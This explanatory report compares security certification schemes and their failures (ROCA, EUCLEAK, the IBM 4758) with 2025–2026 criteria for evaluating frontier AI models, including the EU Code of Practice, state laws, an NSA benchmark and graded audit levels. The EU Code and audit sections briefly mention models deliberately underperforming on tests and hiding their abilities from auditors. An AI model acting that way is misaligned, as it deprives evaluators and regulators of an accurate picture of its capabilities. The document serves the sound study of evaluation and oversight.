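| F5 BIG-IP 17.5.0, network software | CSEC, Sweden | Protection Profile |
| Blancco File Eraser 8.7.1 | EUCC | EAL2, with additions |
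| Nokia Lightspan access node | EUCC | EAL3, with additions |
| L4Re Secure Separation Kernel | EUCC | EAL4, with additions |

The German and Swedish certificates date from the last week of February 2026, shortly before the deadline for finishing evaluations under national schemes. The last entry is the type of product for which NSA had withdrawn its profile, although it had required considerably more than EAL4.

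### The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria

The 2022 edition brought the American practice into the international standard by restoring exact conformance and adding a part on how to write evaluation methods and activities. Profile writers can now derive their own activities from the general methodology, which previously had to serve every type of product.

The edition also allows "direct rationale" profiles, which have no security objectives for the product and instead link each requirement directly to a threat or an organisational policy. These profiles still include objectives for the product's surroundings, such as a competent administrator. The final draft of the accompanying methodology, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), therefore has two procedures for checking a profile's objectives.

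NIAP's *Protection Profile for Retransmission Device* (2025), for small devices that sit between a user's equipment and an untrusted network, follows the new model. It requires exact conformance and states objectives only for the environment, not for the product. The link between threats and requirements is therefore the only explanation of why each requirement is there. But under several threats, the published text still contains a note to add the correct requirements later, so a reader cannot yet check that the requirements deal with those threats.

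Stated objectives were not what weakened evaluation, since fixing it did not require removing them. The operating system profile has five objectives for the product, including accountability and protected storage, alongside its numbered tests. Test 26 would be the same if NIAP deleted those objectives.

The standard still accommodates both approaches. The latest edition of its first part, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), includes rules for exact, strict and demonstrable conformance. The fifth part retains all seven assurance levels. European countries had to adopt it by November 2026, according to SIST's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026).

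### FIPS 140

FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules, is a useful comparison. These modules are the hardware or software that encrypts data, signs messages and handles keys. Vendors choose and pay the laboratories, as they do under the Common Criteria, and a government programme run by NIST and its Canadian partner reviews the reports. But the laboratories follow derived test requirements, which break the standard into individual assertions and specify what the vendor must supply and what the tester must do for each one.

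Much of this testing can follow exact rules because cryptography has right answers. The operating system profile applies the same kind of test to random number generators. The evaluator runs 15 trials, feeding the generator known inputs each time and comparing its second block of output with the expected value. If the block is wrong, the generator fails, regardless of who paid for the test. Rolf notes that NIAP requires a certificate from NIST's programme for testing cryptographic algorithms, so vendors cannot substitute a laboratory's opinion.

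A lenient laboratory should therefore have less to offer a vendor than it would under open criteria. But the tests show only that a module follows the standard. Until 2014 NIST's standard for random number generators included a method called Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST dropped it after press reports that NSA had put a back door in it. Modules that implemented the method correctly had passed their tests, and more careful work by the laboratories would not have changed the result.

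Exact tests have not made the process quick either. In 2023 and 2024, finished laboratory reports often waited more than a year for government review. NIST responded by issuing interim certificates and working on automation. It also decided that certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, would lose active status in September 2026, which gave vendors another reason to submit modules under its successor. NIAP had run short of validators twenty years earlier, when its criteria were much more open. Government reviewers were a bottleneck in both schemes. Long waits matter in security because a vendor may have to choose between fixing a module promptly and keeping the certified version on sale.

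### More specific and shallower

The change is easiest to see in operating systems, where the criteria for ordinary commercial products can be compared across nearly four decades:

| | Orange Book, C2 (1985) | Controlled Access Protection Profile (1999) | Operating system profile 4.3 (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated objectives | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design evidence | Philosophy of protection; interfaces between modules | Every external interface; a design divided into subsystems | Manuals and the description in the Security Target |
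| Testing | The developer's tests, plus at least five attacks the team designs | The developer's tests, plus independent tests the evaluator chooses | Prescribed tests, numbered up to 81 in the main requirements |
| Clearing of reused storage | Required | Required | Required only for cryptographic keys |

The criteria have become far more specific about testing, but evaluators see less of the design than they did in 1999. Under the Orange Book's B1 class, evaluators saw even more than in 1999, because they read the source code.

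According to the second proposition, the Common Criteria lost rigour because its profiles stated objectives. Objectives appear in every column of the table, so they cannot explain why the columns differ. Open criteria did cause trouble before 2009. In 2006, Larsen and colleagues found that detailed test requirements were missing, and NIAP later supplied them. But the largest deliberate cut in depth came with those requirements, because depth was costly and its benefit doubtful.

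Writing exact tests also did not require NIAP to stop looking inside products. The joint profile with Germany had combined prescribed activities with design documents, and NIAP could have kept both if it had thought the documents worth the effort.

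## How certified products fared

The Common Criteria countries cut back on detailed examination because they had come to doubt that it made products safer. If they were right, products with high assurance levels should have had just as many serious flaws as products with low ones. The largest attempt to check this is sec-certs, a project at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic that collects certification documents and analyses them by computer. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) matched certificates with publicly known vulnerabilities.

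### Matching certificates to vulnerabilities

The researchers downloaded the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates from the Common Criteria website, along with the certification reports and Security Targets. They took the known flaws from the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists the product versions that each flaw affects. Product names in the database often differ from the titles on certificates, so a program looked for entries with the same vendor, a matching version number and a similar name. Two of the researchers checked the results for 100 certificates, and 89 percent of the matches were right.

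The program found a database entry for only 684 certificates. Just over half of these, 362, had at least one known vulnerability, for a total of 3,114 vulnerabilities. The true numbers are probably higher, because the database is incomplete and the researchers had tuned the program to avoid false matches even if that meant missing some real ones.

About 41 percent of the vulnerabilities were already public when the product received its certificate. Vendors may have patched some of them in the certified version, but they generally do not publish which. The most common weaknesses, such as buffer overflows and poor input checking, were also common in open-source software.

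### Assurance levels and severity

Janovsky and colleagues then tested whether products with higher assurance levels had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. They counted only vulnerabilities that became public while the certificate was valid, and measured severity by the average score on the industry's standard scale from 0 to 10. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative figure means products with higher levels tended to do better, and a figure near 0 means the level made little difference.

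They did this for the overall level and for individual assurance requirements, which have levels of their own:

| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02* | −0.28 |
| Control over changes to the product | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Coverage of the developer's tests | −0.03* | −0.33 |
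| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Specification of functions and interfaces | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Security objectives | −0.07 | −0.14* |
| Procedures for fixing flaws | 0.06* | 0.14* |

*Not a statistically significant negative correlation at the 1 percent level.

A product's overall assurance level had almost no connection with its number of vulnerabilities, but products with higher levels tended to have less severe ones. Janovsky and colleagues call the correlations with severity strong, but "modest" seems fairer. Squaring the correlation of −0.28 gives about 0.08, so the assurance level accounts for roughly 8 percent of the variation in the severity rankings. This is still some evidence that closer examination brought a benefit.

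The row on security objectives is relevant to the claim that stated objectives weakened certification. At the lower of this requirement's two levels, a Security Target includes objectives only for the product's surroundings. At the higher level, it also includes objectives for the product itself. Products at the higher level had slightly fewer vulnerabilities, whereas they should have had more if the claim were true. But EAL1 requires the lower level and every EAL above it requires the higher one, so this comparison largely repeats the one between low and high EALs.

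All these correlations combine very different types of product. If simple devices tend to get high levels and also tend to have milder flaws, high levels will correlate with milder flaws even if evaluation has no effect. The researchers also had to leave out smart cards, which receive some of the deepest evaluations, because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database. They found only two distinct vulnerabilities in smart cards, affecting 23 certificates.

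The number of known flaws also depends on how hard people look for them. A widely used operating system attracts many researchers, while an obscure product may attract none. Vendors with better procedures for fixing flaws had slightly more vulnerabilities on record, perhaps because they received and published more reports. The statistical test covered only negative correlations, so it could not show whether this positive one was significant.

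Another difficulty is that the researchers counted flaws anywhere in a product, even in parts that were not evaluated. They give the example of a network camera certified in Norway on the assumption that attackers could not connect anything to the local network. The evaluators therefore probably never tested the network interface. A flaw there would matter to the camera's owner but would not show that the evaluators had done their job badly.

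Janovsky and colleagues read 25 official updates to the certificates of products with known vulnerabilities. Several vendors argued, in analyses the public cannot read, that the flaw lay outside the evaluated part of the product. One vendor changed the user guidance so that a vulnerable feature would stay switched off. Another took three years to fix three flaws that had been public before certification.

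### Four causes of failure

Correlations can't explain why an evaluation missed a particular flaw, but individual cases sometimes can. The main possible causes are:

- Vague criteria: the requirement was so open that an evaluator could know of the weakness and still pass the product.
- Narrow scope: the weakness was in a part that nobody had to evaluate.
- Shallow examination: evaluators could have found the weakness with methods known at the time, but did not look closely enough.
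- An unknown attack: nobody had published the method needed to exploit the weakness.

Vague wording and a lack of oversight probably both contributed to the failure of the British PIN entry devices.

### The IBM 4758

The IBM 4758 was a circuit card costing about $4,000 that banks used to protect their secret keys. It had a sealed casing with sensors for temperature and X-rays, and was the first device of its kind to pass level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140-1. IBM supplied it with free banking software that controlled what each employee could do with the keys. The software was supposed to require at least two people for any sensitive operation.

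Clayton and Bond (2003) set up a simulated bank and combined several flaws in this software to extract a key that a thief could use to calculate customers' PINs. The attack left the casing intact and needed only one insider with limited permissions. In a real bank, one such key would have covered tens of thousands of accounts.

In November 2001, the attackers published answers to common questions in the University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*. They said that the hardware and its built-in firmware had passed level 4 and the operating system level 3, but that nobody had validated the banking software. They acknowledged that they had therefore not broken the FIPS validation, but asked what assurance a bank could get from a validation that left out the interface its staff used. They also wrote that they had told IBM's developers about this type of attack almost a year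 earlier and saw no sign of a fix in the latest manual.

The cause was the validation's narrow scope. It had never covered the banking software, so NIST had no false certificate to withdraw. FIPS 140's test requirements were already unusually exact, and making them more exact would not have helped unless they also covered this software.

### Smart cards that fell short of their own documents

Two smart card failures seem more likely to have resulted from shallow examination. The Athena IDProtect card, certified in France, had a timing flaw that could reveal its secret keys. The card contained a separately certified toolbox with secure and fast versions of its cryptographic functions. The toolbox's Security Target stated that the fast versions had no protection against attacks that measure power consumption. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the card probably used the fast versions by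 mistake. If so, the card's evaluators had the warning in the Security Target and should have checked which versions the card used.

In the other case, Bernstein et al. recovered 184 secret keys generated by Taiwanese government smart cards. The manufacturer and the issuing authority had both advertised the cards as having passed stringent certification. The researchers concluded from the keys that the cards' random number generators fell far short of the certification standards. The standards were therefore clear enough for outsiders to tell that the cards did not meet them. But the researchers had searched more than two million keys, and a laboratory that tested a few good cards might have found nothing wrong.

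### ROCA

In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University, including two who later worked on sec-certs, reported a flaw called ROCA in a software library for Infineon's security chips. The library generated keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA key depends on two large secret primes. Their product can be public because working out the primes from it should be practically impossible.

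Finding large primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon used a shortcut. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, worked out that every prime *p* from the library had the form

*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

where *M* is a known number, the product of the first several dozen primes or more, and only *k* and *a* are secret. For a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long, but *k* and *a* together contain only 99 bits of randomness.

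An attacker can guess *a*, which partly reveals *p*, and then calculate the rest of *p* with a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1996. The full *M* allows far too many values of *a* to try. The researchers' main advance was to replace *M* with a smaller number that divides it, which leaves far fewer guesses but still enough information for Coppersmith's method to work. Breaking a 2048-bit key would take at most 100 years on a single processor core, and an attacker could divide the work among thousands of cores.

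The researchers estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. They found it in 55 percent of the keys they checked from a random sample of about 130,000 Estonian citizens. Certificates were also of limited help in tracing affected products. According to Janovsky and colleagues, a warning sent to EU governments in June 2017 named two card products, but Estonia's identity card used a different certified chip with the same library. The Estonian government did not learn that its card was affected until September, shortly before an election with online voting.

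Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* dates the first use of the method to around 2010, and Nemec and colleagues traced the code to 2012 at the latest. The flaw therefore went unnoticed for at least five years. Janovsky and colleagues linked it directly to 16 certificates and found 119 more that referred to those. These figures don't show how many evaluations missed the flaw, because evaluators of a finished card may rely on earlier work on its chip.

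Infineon replied that BSI, the German certification body, had certified the function, and that nobody had known of any mathematical weakness or found one during certification. Ansper (2017) said in a talk in Estonia that fast methods of generating primes had no known weaknesses at the time, and that certification shows only that a product's functions follow their specification. BSI helped Infineon develop a replacement, which also went through certification.

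The main cause was an unknown attack, but the examination could also have been deeper. The researchers, who had no access to the library's code, started from a large number of keys and noticed that when the primes were divided by small numbers, some remainders appeared more often than others. Evaluators could have noticed this too, and such a pattern should be worrying even if nobody yet knows how to exploit it. Nemec and colleagues report that Infineon supplied the library for certification without its source code, but EAL5 requires the full implementation, so this may apply only to later evaluations of products that used the library.

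### EUCLEAK

Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, described another flaw in Infineon's library, this time in a signature method called ECDSA. Roche demonstrated it on a YubiKey, a small device that people plug into a computer to prove their identity when they log in. For each signature, the chip picks a new secret number *k* and calculates

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

where *d* is the permanent secret key. The attacker can learn all the other values, so anyone who discovers *k* for a single signature can solve the equation for *d* and make a copy of the device.

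The time Infineon's chips took to calculate *k*⁻¹ depended on the numbers involved. The library disguised *k* by multiplying it by a random number, but that number was too small. Roche recorded the chip's electromagnetic emissions with a probe and reconstructed *k* from the timing. An attacker would need to open the device, measure it for a few minutes with about €10,000 of equipment, and spend up to a day on calculations.

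According to Roche, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations, all at one of the two highest levels of vulnerability analysis. These evaluators had to look for practical attacks of any kind, so vague criteria were not the problem. They missed the flaw partly because the attack was unknown. Roche knew of no published attack on this version of the algorithm, although researchers had attacked a related version.

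However, timing leaks were a known danger, and the varying times were visible in Roche's early measurements. Evaluators also had access to the source code, which Roche did not. This suggests that shallow examination contributed to the failure. But Roche took two years, with long breaks, to develop the attack, and a commercial laboratory could hardly have spent that long on one suspicion. A prescribed test might have caught the flaw. If the criteria had required every calculation on a secret number to take the same time, the library would have failed even if nobody knew how to exploit the difference.

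Roche informed Infineon and the German and French certification bodies in April 2024, and Infineon had a working patch by July. BSI later issued three new certificates for Infineon chips with updated software and was still analysing other products, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. In heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*, BSI said German identity documents were safe because they did not combine Infineon's chips with Infineon's library. In its answers, BSI addressed which products were affected but did not explain why so many evaluations had missed the flaw.

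### The missing comparison

No study has compared goal-based criteria with prescribed tests while keeping everything else equal. Researchers would need products of the same type, examined to the same depth by similar laboratories, that attracted similar attention from attackers. Existing certificates make this difficult because the American profiles and the European smart card evaluations differ in product type and depth as well as in how exact their tests are. Janovsky and colleagues also had to leave smart cards out. In their data, a low assurance level can therefore mean shallow examination, prescribed tests or both.

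Nobody has measured how much certification itself improves security either. That would require comparing certified products with similar uncertified ones, or obtaining the figures on flaws and fixes that laboratories mostly keep confidential. Nobody has measured the effect of letting vendors choose their laboratories.

None of the five products failed mainly because of vague criteria. But all five were cryptographic hardware, where a researcher can prove a failure by producing a secret key, so these cases cannot settle how much harm vague criteria do. Vague criteria may do more harm where it is less clear what counts as a failure.

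NIAP's removal of design documents from its operating system profile in 2015 may be the nearest thing to a natural experiment. Comparing products certified before and after the change could show whether the loss of depth mattered. It would show little about how setting goals compares with prescribing tests, because both versions prescribed the evaluators' activities. Researchers would also need to account for changes in how many flaws people were finding in all software.

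## How criteria for frontier AI evaluations are written, 2025 and 2026

Frontier AI developers now work under several sets of criteria. Most state a goal or require a process, and few prescribe a test. A process requirement makes a company take a step, such as assessing a model's risks before release, but doesn't specify the method or the passing result. An official can easily check whether the company took the step, but needs expertise to judge whether the company did it well.

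The main texts also differ in who has to follow them, who checks and who can change the criteria:

| Text | Who must comply | Who checks | Who can change the criteria | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Companies with the most advanced models, if they sign | The Commission's AI Office, and outside evaluators whom the company chooses | The European Commission | Published in July 2025; enforcement of the law behind it due from August 2026 for new models |
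| California's SB 53 | Mainly developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The state's Attorney General | The legislature; each company writes its own framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The state's Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The legislature, and the new office through rules | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
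| US executive order of June 2026 | Nobody; developers may take part | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | The NSA and other federal agencies | Final since August, but unpublished |
| Paris Call | Its signatories, without legal force | Outside testers, in some cases | The signatories | Signed in November 2026 |

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which broadly means large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps) poses such risk. Companies must evaluate these models with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but the Act does not contain any.

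A voluntary Code of Practice offers one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Hill (2025) reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that nearly 1,000 participants contributed to it. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who led the drafting of its safety chapter, acknowledge in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Hill also reported that the AI Office could enforce the underlying rules from August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones.

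In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the lead drafters say they had 5 to 15 companies in mind for the chapter. They warn that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years, and urge the Commission to narrow the group again.

Suppose a company that has signed the Code wants to know whether its new model could help someone build a biological weapon. This falls under one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The others are loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The company then has to do the following:

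1. **Describe the danger.** It writes scenarios of how the harm might come about, in whatever number and detail are appropriate.
2. **Set tiers.** It defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explains how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable.
3. **Test the model.** It may use question sets, attempts to break the safeguards, studies of how much the model helps people with a task, or other methods. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to look for behaviour that nobody expected.
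4. **Draw out the model's full ability.** Its efforts must at least match those of the attackers in the scenarios.
5. **Decide.** It compares the results with the tiers, adds a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.
6. **Report.** It sends the AI Office all the relevant results and explains how it ran and scored the tests. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

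Two companies could follow all six steps and still ask their models different questions, set different tiers and reach opposite decisions about similar models. The Code does set a quality standard, "high scientific and technical rigour", which requires results to be accurate within the test, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. The glossary gives examples of how to show this, such as using large enough samples, keeping test questions out of the training data and repeating tests under varied conditions, but a company may use other methods.

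The chapter repeatedly uses the word "appropriate", which its glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means the methods that the companies with these models accept as best, so the industry partly sets its own standard. Model evaluations must meet a stricter standard. They must be at least "state of the art", meaning at the forefront of research and beyond best practice, so a company can't defend a weak evaluation by showing that its competitors' are just as weak.

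The rules on elicitation require a company to minimise the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities, including the risk that the model deliberately performs badly. Because the rules set a goal, they become more demanding as attackers improve, whereas a fixed list of questions could become too easy within months.

But someone has to judge whether the company's efforts were good enough. The lead drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and they worried that nobody there had the job of following developments in frontier AI. The US Common Criteria scheme ran short of experienced reviewers when its criteria were similarly open.

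The Code's goals can also be quite exact. Signatories must protect their unreleased models from theft, including by a group that the glossary describes as roughly as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. This description resembles the scoring of attackers in smart card evaluation. The Code gives no comparable description of the person who might misuse a model to build a weapon, and each company describes that person in its own scenarios.

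The Code's clause closest to a prescribed test lets a company skip some duties, including outside evaluation, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, within a negligible margin of error, and the company must have no reason to foresee materially greater risk. The clause defines a passing result, but the company chooses the benchmarks and may disregard a small increase in capability that does not materially increase the risk. If the earlier model was on the market before the Code was published, it need not have gone through the Code's process.

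### Outside evaluators under the Code

Before releasing a model, a signatory must have it tested by independent external evaluators as well as its own staff. Similarly safe models are exempt, and so are companies that search early and find no qualified evaluators. A public call open for 20 business days, for example, is a sufficient search. A company that uses the second exemption must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

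The Code's qualifications for evaluators resemble the Orange Book's rules about evaluators' degrees. Outside evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience with model evaluations, and a secure way to handle information. For evaluation teams in general, the Code suggests a relevant doctorate, a published evaluation method or three years' work in the field. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, which is about the minimum the Orange Book recommended for testing C-class products and far less than its minimum for A1.

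The company chooses its evaluators, as vendors chose their laboratories under the Common Criteria. Those laboratories needed accreditation, but the Code has no accreditation scheme for evaluators. It defines "independent external" to exclude anyone who depends on the company financially, operationally or through its management. The definition leaves unclear whether an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer's fees counts as financially dependent.

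Other clauses protect the evaluators' work. A company may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model on the questions. It must pass any available reports from the evaluators to the AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluators keep control over publication.

After release, the company must also give "an adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay their findings for no more than 30 business days. Officials could easily agree on whether a company exceeded the 30 days, but might disagree on whether three evaluators were an adequate number.

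CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the chapter might shape expectations for frontier AI worldwide. Its drafters asked the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates in rare cases. They also wanted the AI Office to issue guidance between reviews. This guidance could make the chapter's open wording more specific over time, much as official interpretations did for the Orange Book.

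### California and New York

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the legislature then aligned it with California's SB 53. Hochul signed the final version in March 2026.

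The amendment to New York's RAISE Act was more specific about who must comply than about how to evaluate a model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the law now identifies large developers by annual revenue instead of computing power, with the same $500 million threshold as in California. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company above the threshold.

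The New York law requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing their models' risks (Davis Polk, 2026). California has required the same since January 2026. A Californian framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds the developer has chosen for considering a capability potentially catastrophic. The framework must also describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess its models, but the law does not oblige the developer to hire any.

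These laws put a developer in much the same position as a Common Criteria vendor that wrote its own Security Target without following a Protection Profile. The developer decides what to promise, and officials can then hold it to those promises. A broken promise is easier to prove if the developer committed to a precise test and a passing score than if it promised only a suitable assessment, so the penalties could discourage developers from being specific. But the frameworks are public, so customers and journalists can compare them and criticise vague ones.

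New York's requirements may become stricter than California's without another state law. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services has the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and it could use that power to write more detailed requirements. A bipartisan federal draft bill, which Pillsbury (2026) described in June 2026, would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

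### The NSA's classified benchmark

A centre within the NSA wrote the Orange Book as a public document in the early 1980s. In June 2026 President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the same agency the leading role in a scheme with secret criteria. Federal agencies had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

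A developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing meets the definition. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models.

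The White House said on August 3 that it had finalised the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that nobody outside knew which models it covered. The administration later refused to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite a September agreement that followed a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

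A benchmark with a threshold is probably the closest thing to a prescribed test in any of these schemes. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that cyber capability suits such a test unusually well. A model either exploits a software flaw or doesn't, but people disagree about how to measure whether a model could help build a biological weapon.

The result is convincing when the model succeeds. But a model may fail because the tester gave it poor tools or too few attempts, so even this benchmark needs rules about elicitation. Someone also has to judge how many flaws a model must exploit, and how difficult they must be, for it to count as dangerous.

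Keeping the tasks secret stops developers from training their models to do well on them, although the order lets agencies share assessments with developers where appropriate. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu proposed that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, assess the evaluations. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on the developers' money.

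Liu also wanted NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. The order gives NIST only a consulting role, although NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with AI companies on testing. The center's guidance is voluntary.

Critics also dispute that participation in the NSA's scheme is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, describes what happened soon after the order. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. In July the administration reportedly approved a broad launch.

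The centre opposes the administration on many issues, but OpenAI's own statement supports the centre's account. These events show that the government could influence a release, but not that a score on the benchmark decided the outcome. The order does not impose a ban for a high score.

International commitments are even looser. In November 2026, six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but did not agree on common risk limits, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

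### Goals, processes and tests

| Clause | Type | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code: minimise the risk of underestimating a model | Goal | Which techniques are enough |
| EU Code: add an appropriate safety margin | Goal | The size of the margin |
| EU Code: assess systemic risks before release | Required process | The choice of tests and tiers |
| EU Code: have outside evaluators test the model | Required process, with exemptions | Who they are and which tests they run |
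| EU Code: report five random samples per evaluation | Required process, with an exact minimum | Which evaluations are relevant |
| EU Code: score no higher than an earlier model | Close to a prescribed test | Which benchmarks to use |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act: publish and follow a framework | Required process | Most of the framework's content |
| Executive order: compare cyber capability with a threshold | Probably a prescribed test | Unknown, because the benchmark is classified |
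| Paris Call: allow outside testing where appropriate | Goal | When testing is appropriate |

The most exact public clauses concern deadlines, documents and samples. None of them fixes the tasks, the number of attempts and the score at which a developer must act. The EU drafters left methods open because they considered choosing the best ones an "evolving challenge" and wanted to leave room for companies that found better ones. Nibaldi had done the same in 1979 for much the same reason.

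### Four levels of audit

None of these texts grades how thoroughly an outsider must check a developer's claims, as the four AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues do. At each higher level the auditor sees more of the company:

| Level | Duration | Access to models | Access to the company | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off | Written statements; interviews with key staff | Most of what the company says |
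| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the internals of key systems; samples of training and test logs | Safety documents; records of decisions; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; training data; detailed records of computing use | Any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
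| 4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records and checks on the hardware | Also unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Only that nobody has a completely new way of cheating |

Scope widens along with access. A level 1 audit covers one AI system, while a level 3 audit presumes that everything the company does is in scope. Brundage and colleagues want this breadth because an auditor can be right about one system and wrong about the company. They give four ways in which this can happen:

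- The auditor examines the flagship product and misses a riskier model that the company uses internally.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit, so the conclusions no longer apply.
- Each component is safe, but an agent that combines them is not.
- The public product is secure, but thieves could steal the model from a poorly protected training system.

The network camera certified in Norway is an example of the same error in computer security, because its network interface was probably not tested. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditors tend to examine whatever is easiest to see, even if the greater risk lies elsewhere. Detailed test requirements could make that worse if the people writing them chose tests mainly because the tests were easy to specify.

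### Level 1 now, level 2 next

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI because auditors can already do it and it provides meaningful evidence beyond a company's own assessment. Auditors had completed early pilots by January 2026. The researchers estimate that it costs $300,000 to $600,000, with "very high uncertainty". That estimate is within the range the University of Texas gives for a Common Criteria evaluation at EAL4.

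They admit that some other industries would not call such work an audit. A level 1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but may miss abilities that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal. A level 1 audit could therefore miss a company's failure to meet the EU Code's elicitation requirement, one of the Code's most demanding rules.

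Level 2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which they suggest might mean any company that had, within the past year, produced a system less than three months behind the best available. The main difference is that the auditor relies primarily on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's evaluations, looks for signs that the model is hiding its abilities, and confirms that the model it is examining is the one customers use. It also interviews staff to find out whether the company follows its written policies.

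This should expose carelessness and selective reporting of good results, but not determined fraud. It would cost about $1 million or more. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 2 could be ready by mid-year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

Levels 3 and 4 need tools and institutions that did not exist at the time. To rule out hidden training runs, an auditor has to account for the company's use of computing power, which is technically hard. Level 4 adds checks that nobody has tampered with the chips, including destroying sample chips to examine them. Both levels also need auditors whose pay does not come from the company.

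Secure ways of sharing sensitive models are also immature. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried a system that let each side keep its material private during an evaluation, but only with small models that were not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues guessed that level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. Each level would cost several million dollars a year. They thought governments might eventually need level 4 to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's companies.

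### What the levels grade

Like ITSEC's assurance levels, these levels apply to the evidence. In the examples given, a level 1 auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor might confirm that the company's capability tests were reproducible and that it had followed its own release rules. Neither finding means the model is safe, since the release rules might be too weak.

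A buyer could easily take a higher level to mean a safer model, especially if developers advertised their levels the way Common Criteria vendors did. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state their scope, assumptions and conclusions alongside the level, and want a conclusion to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold.

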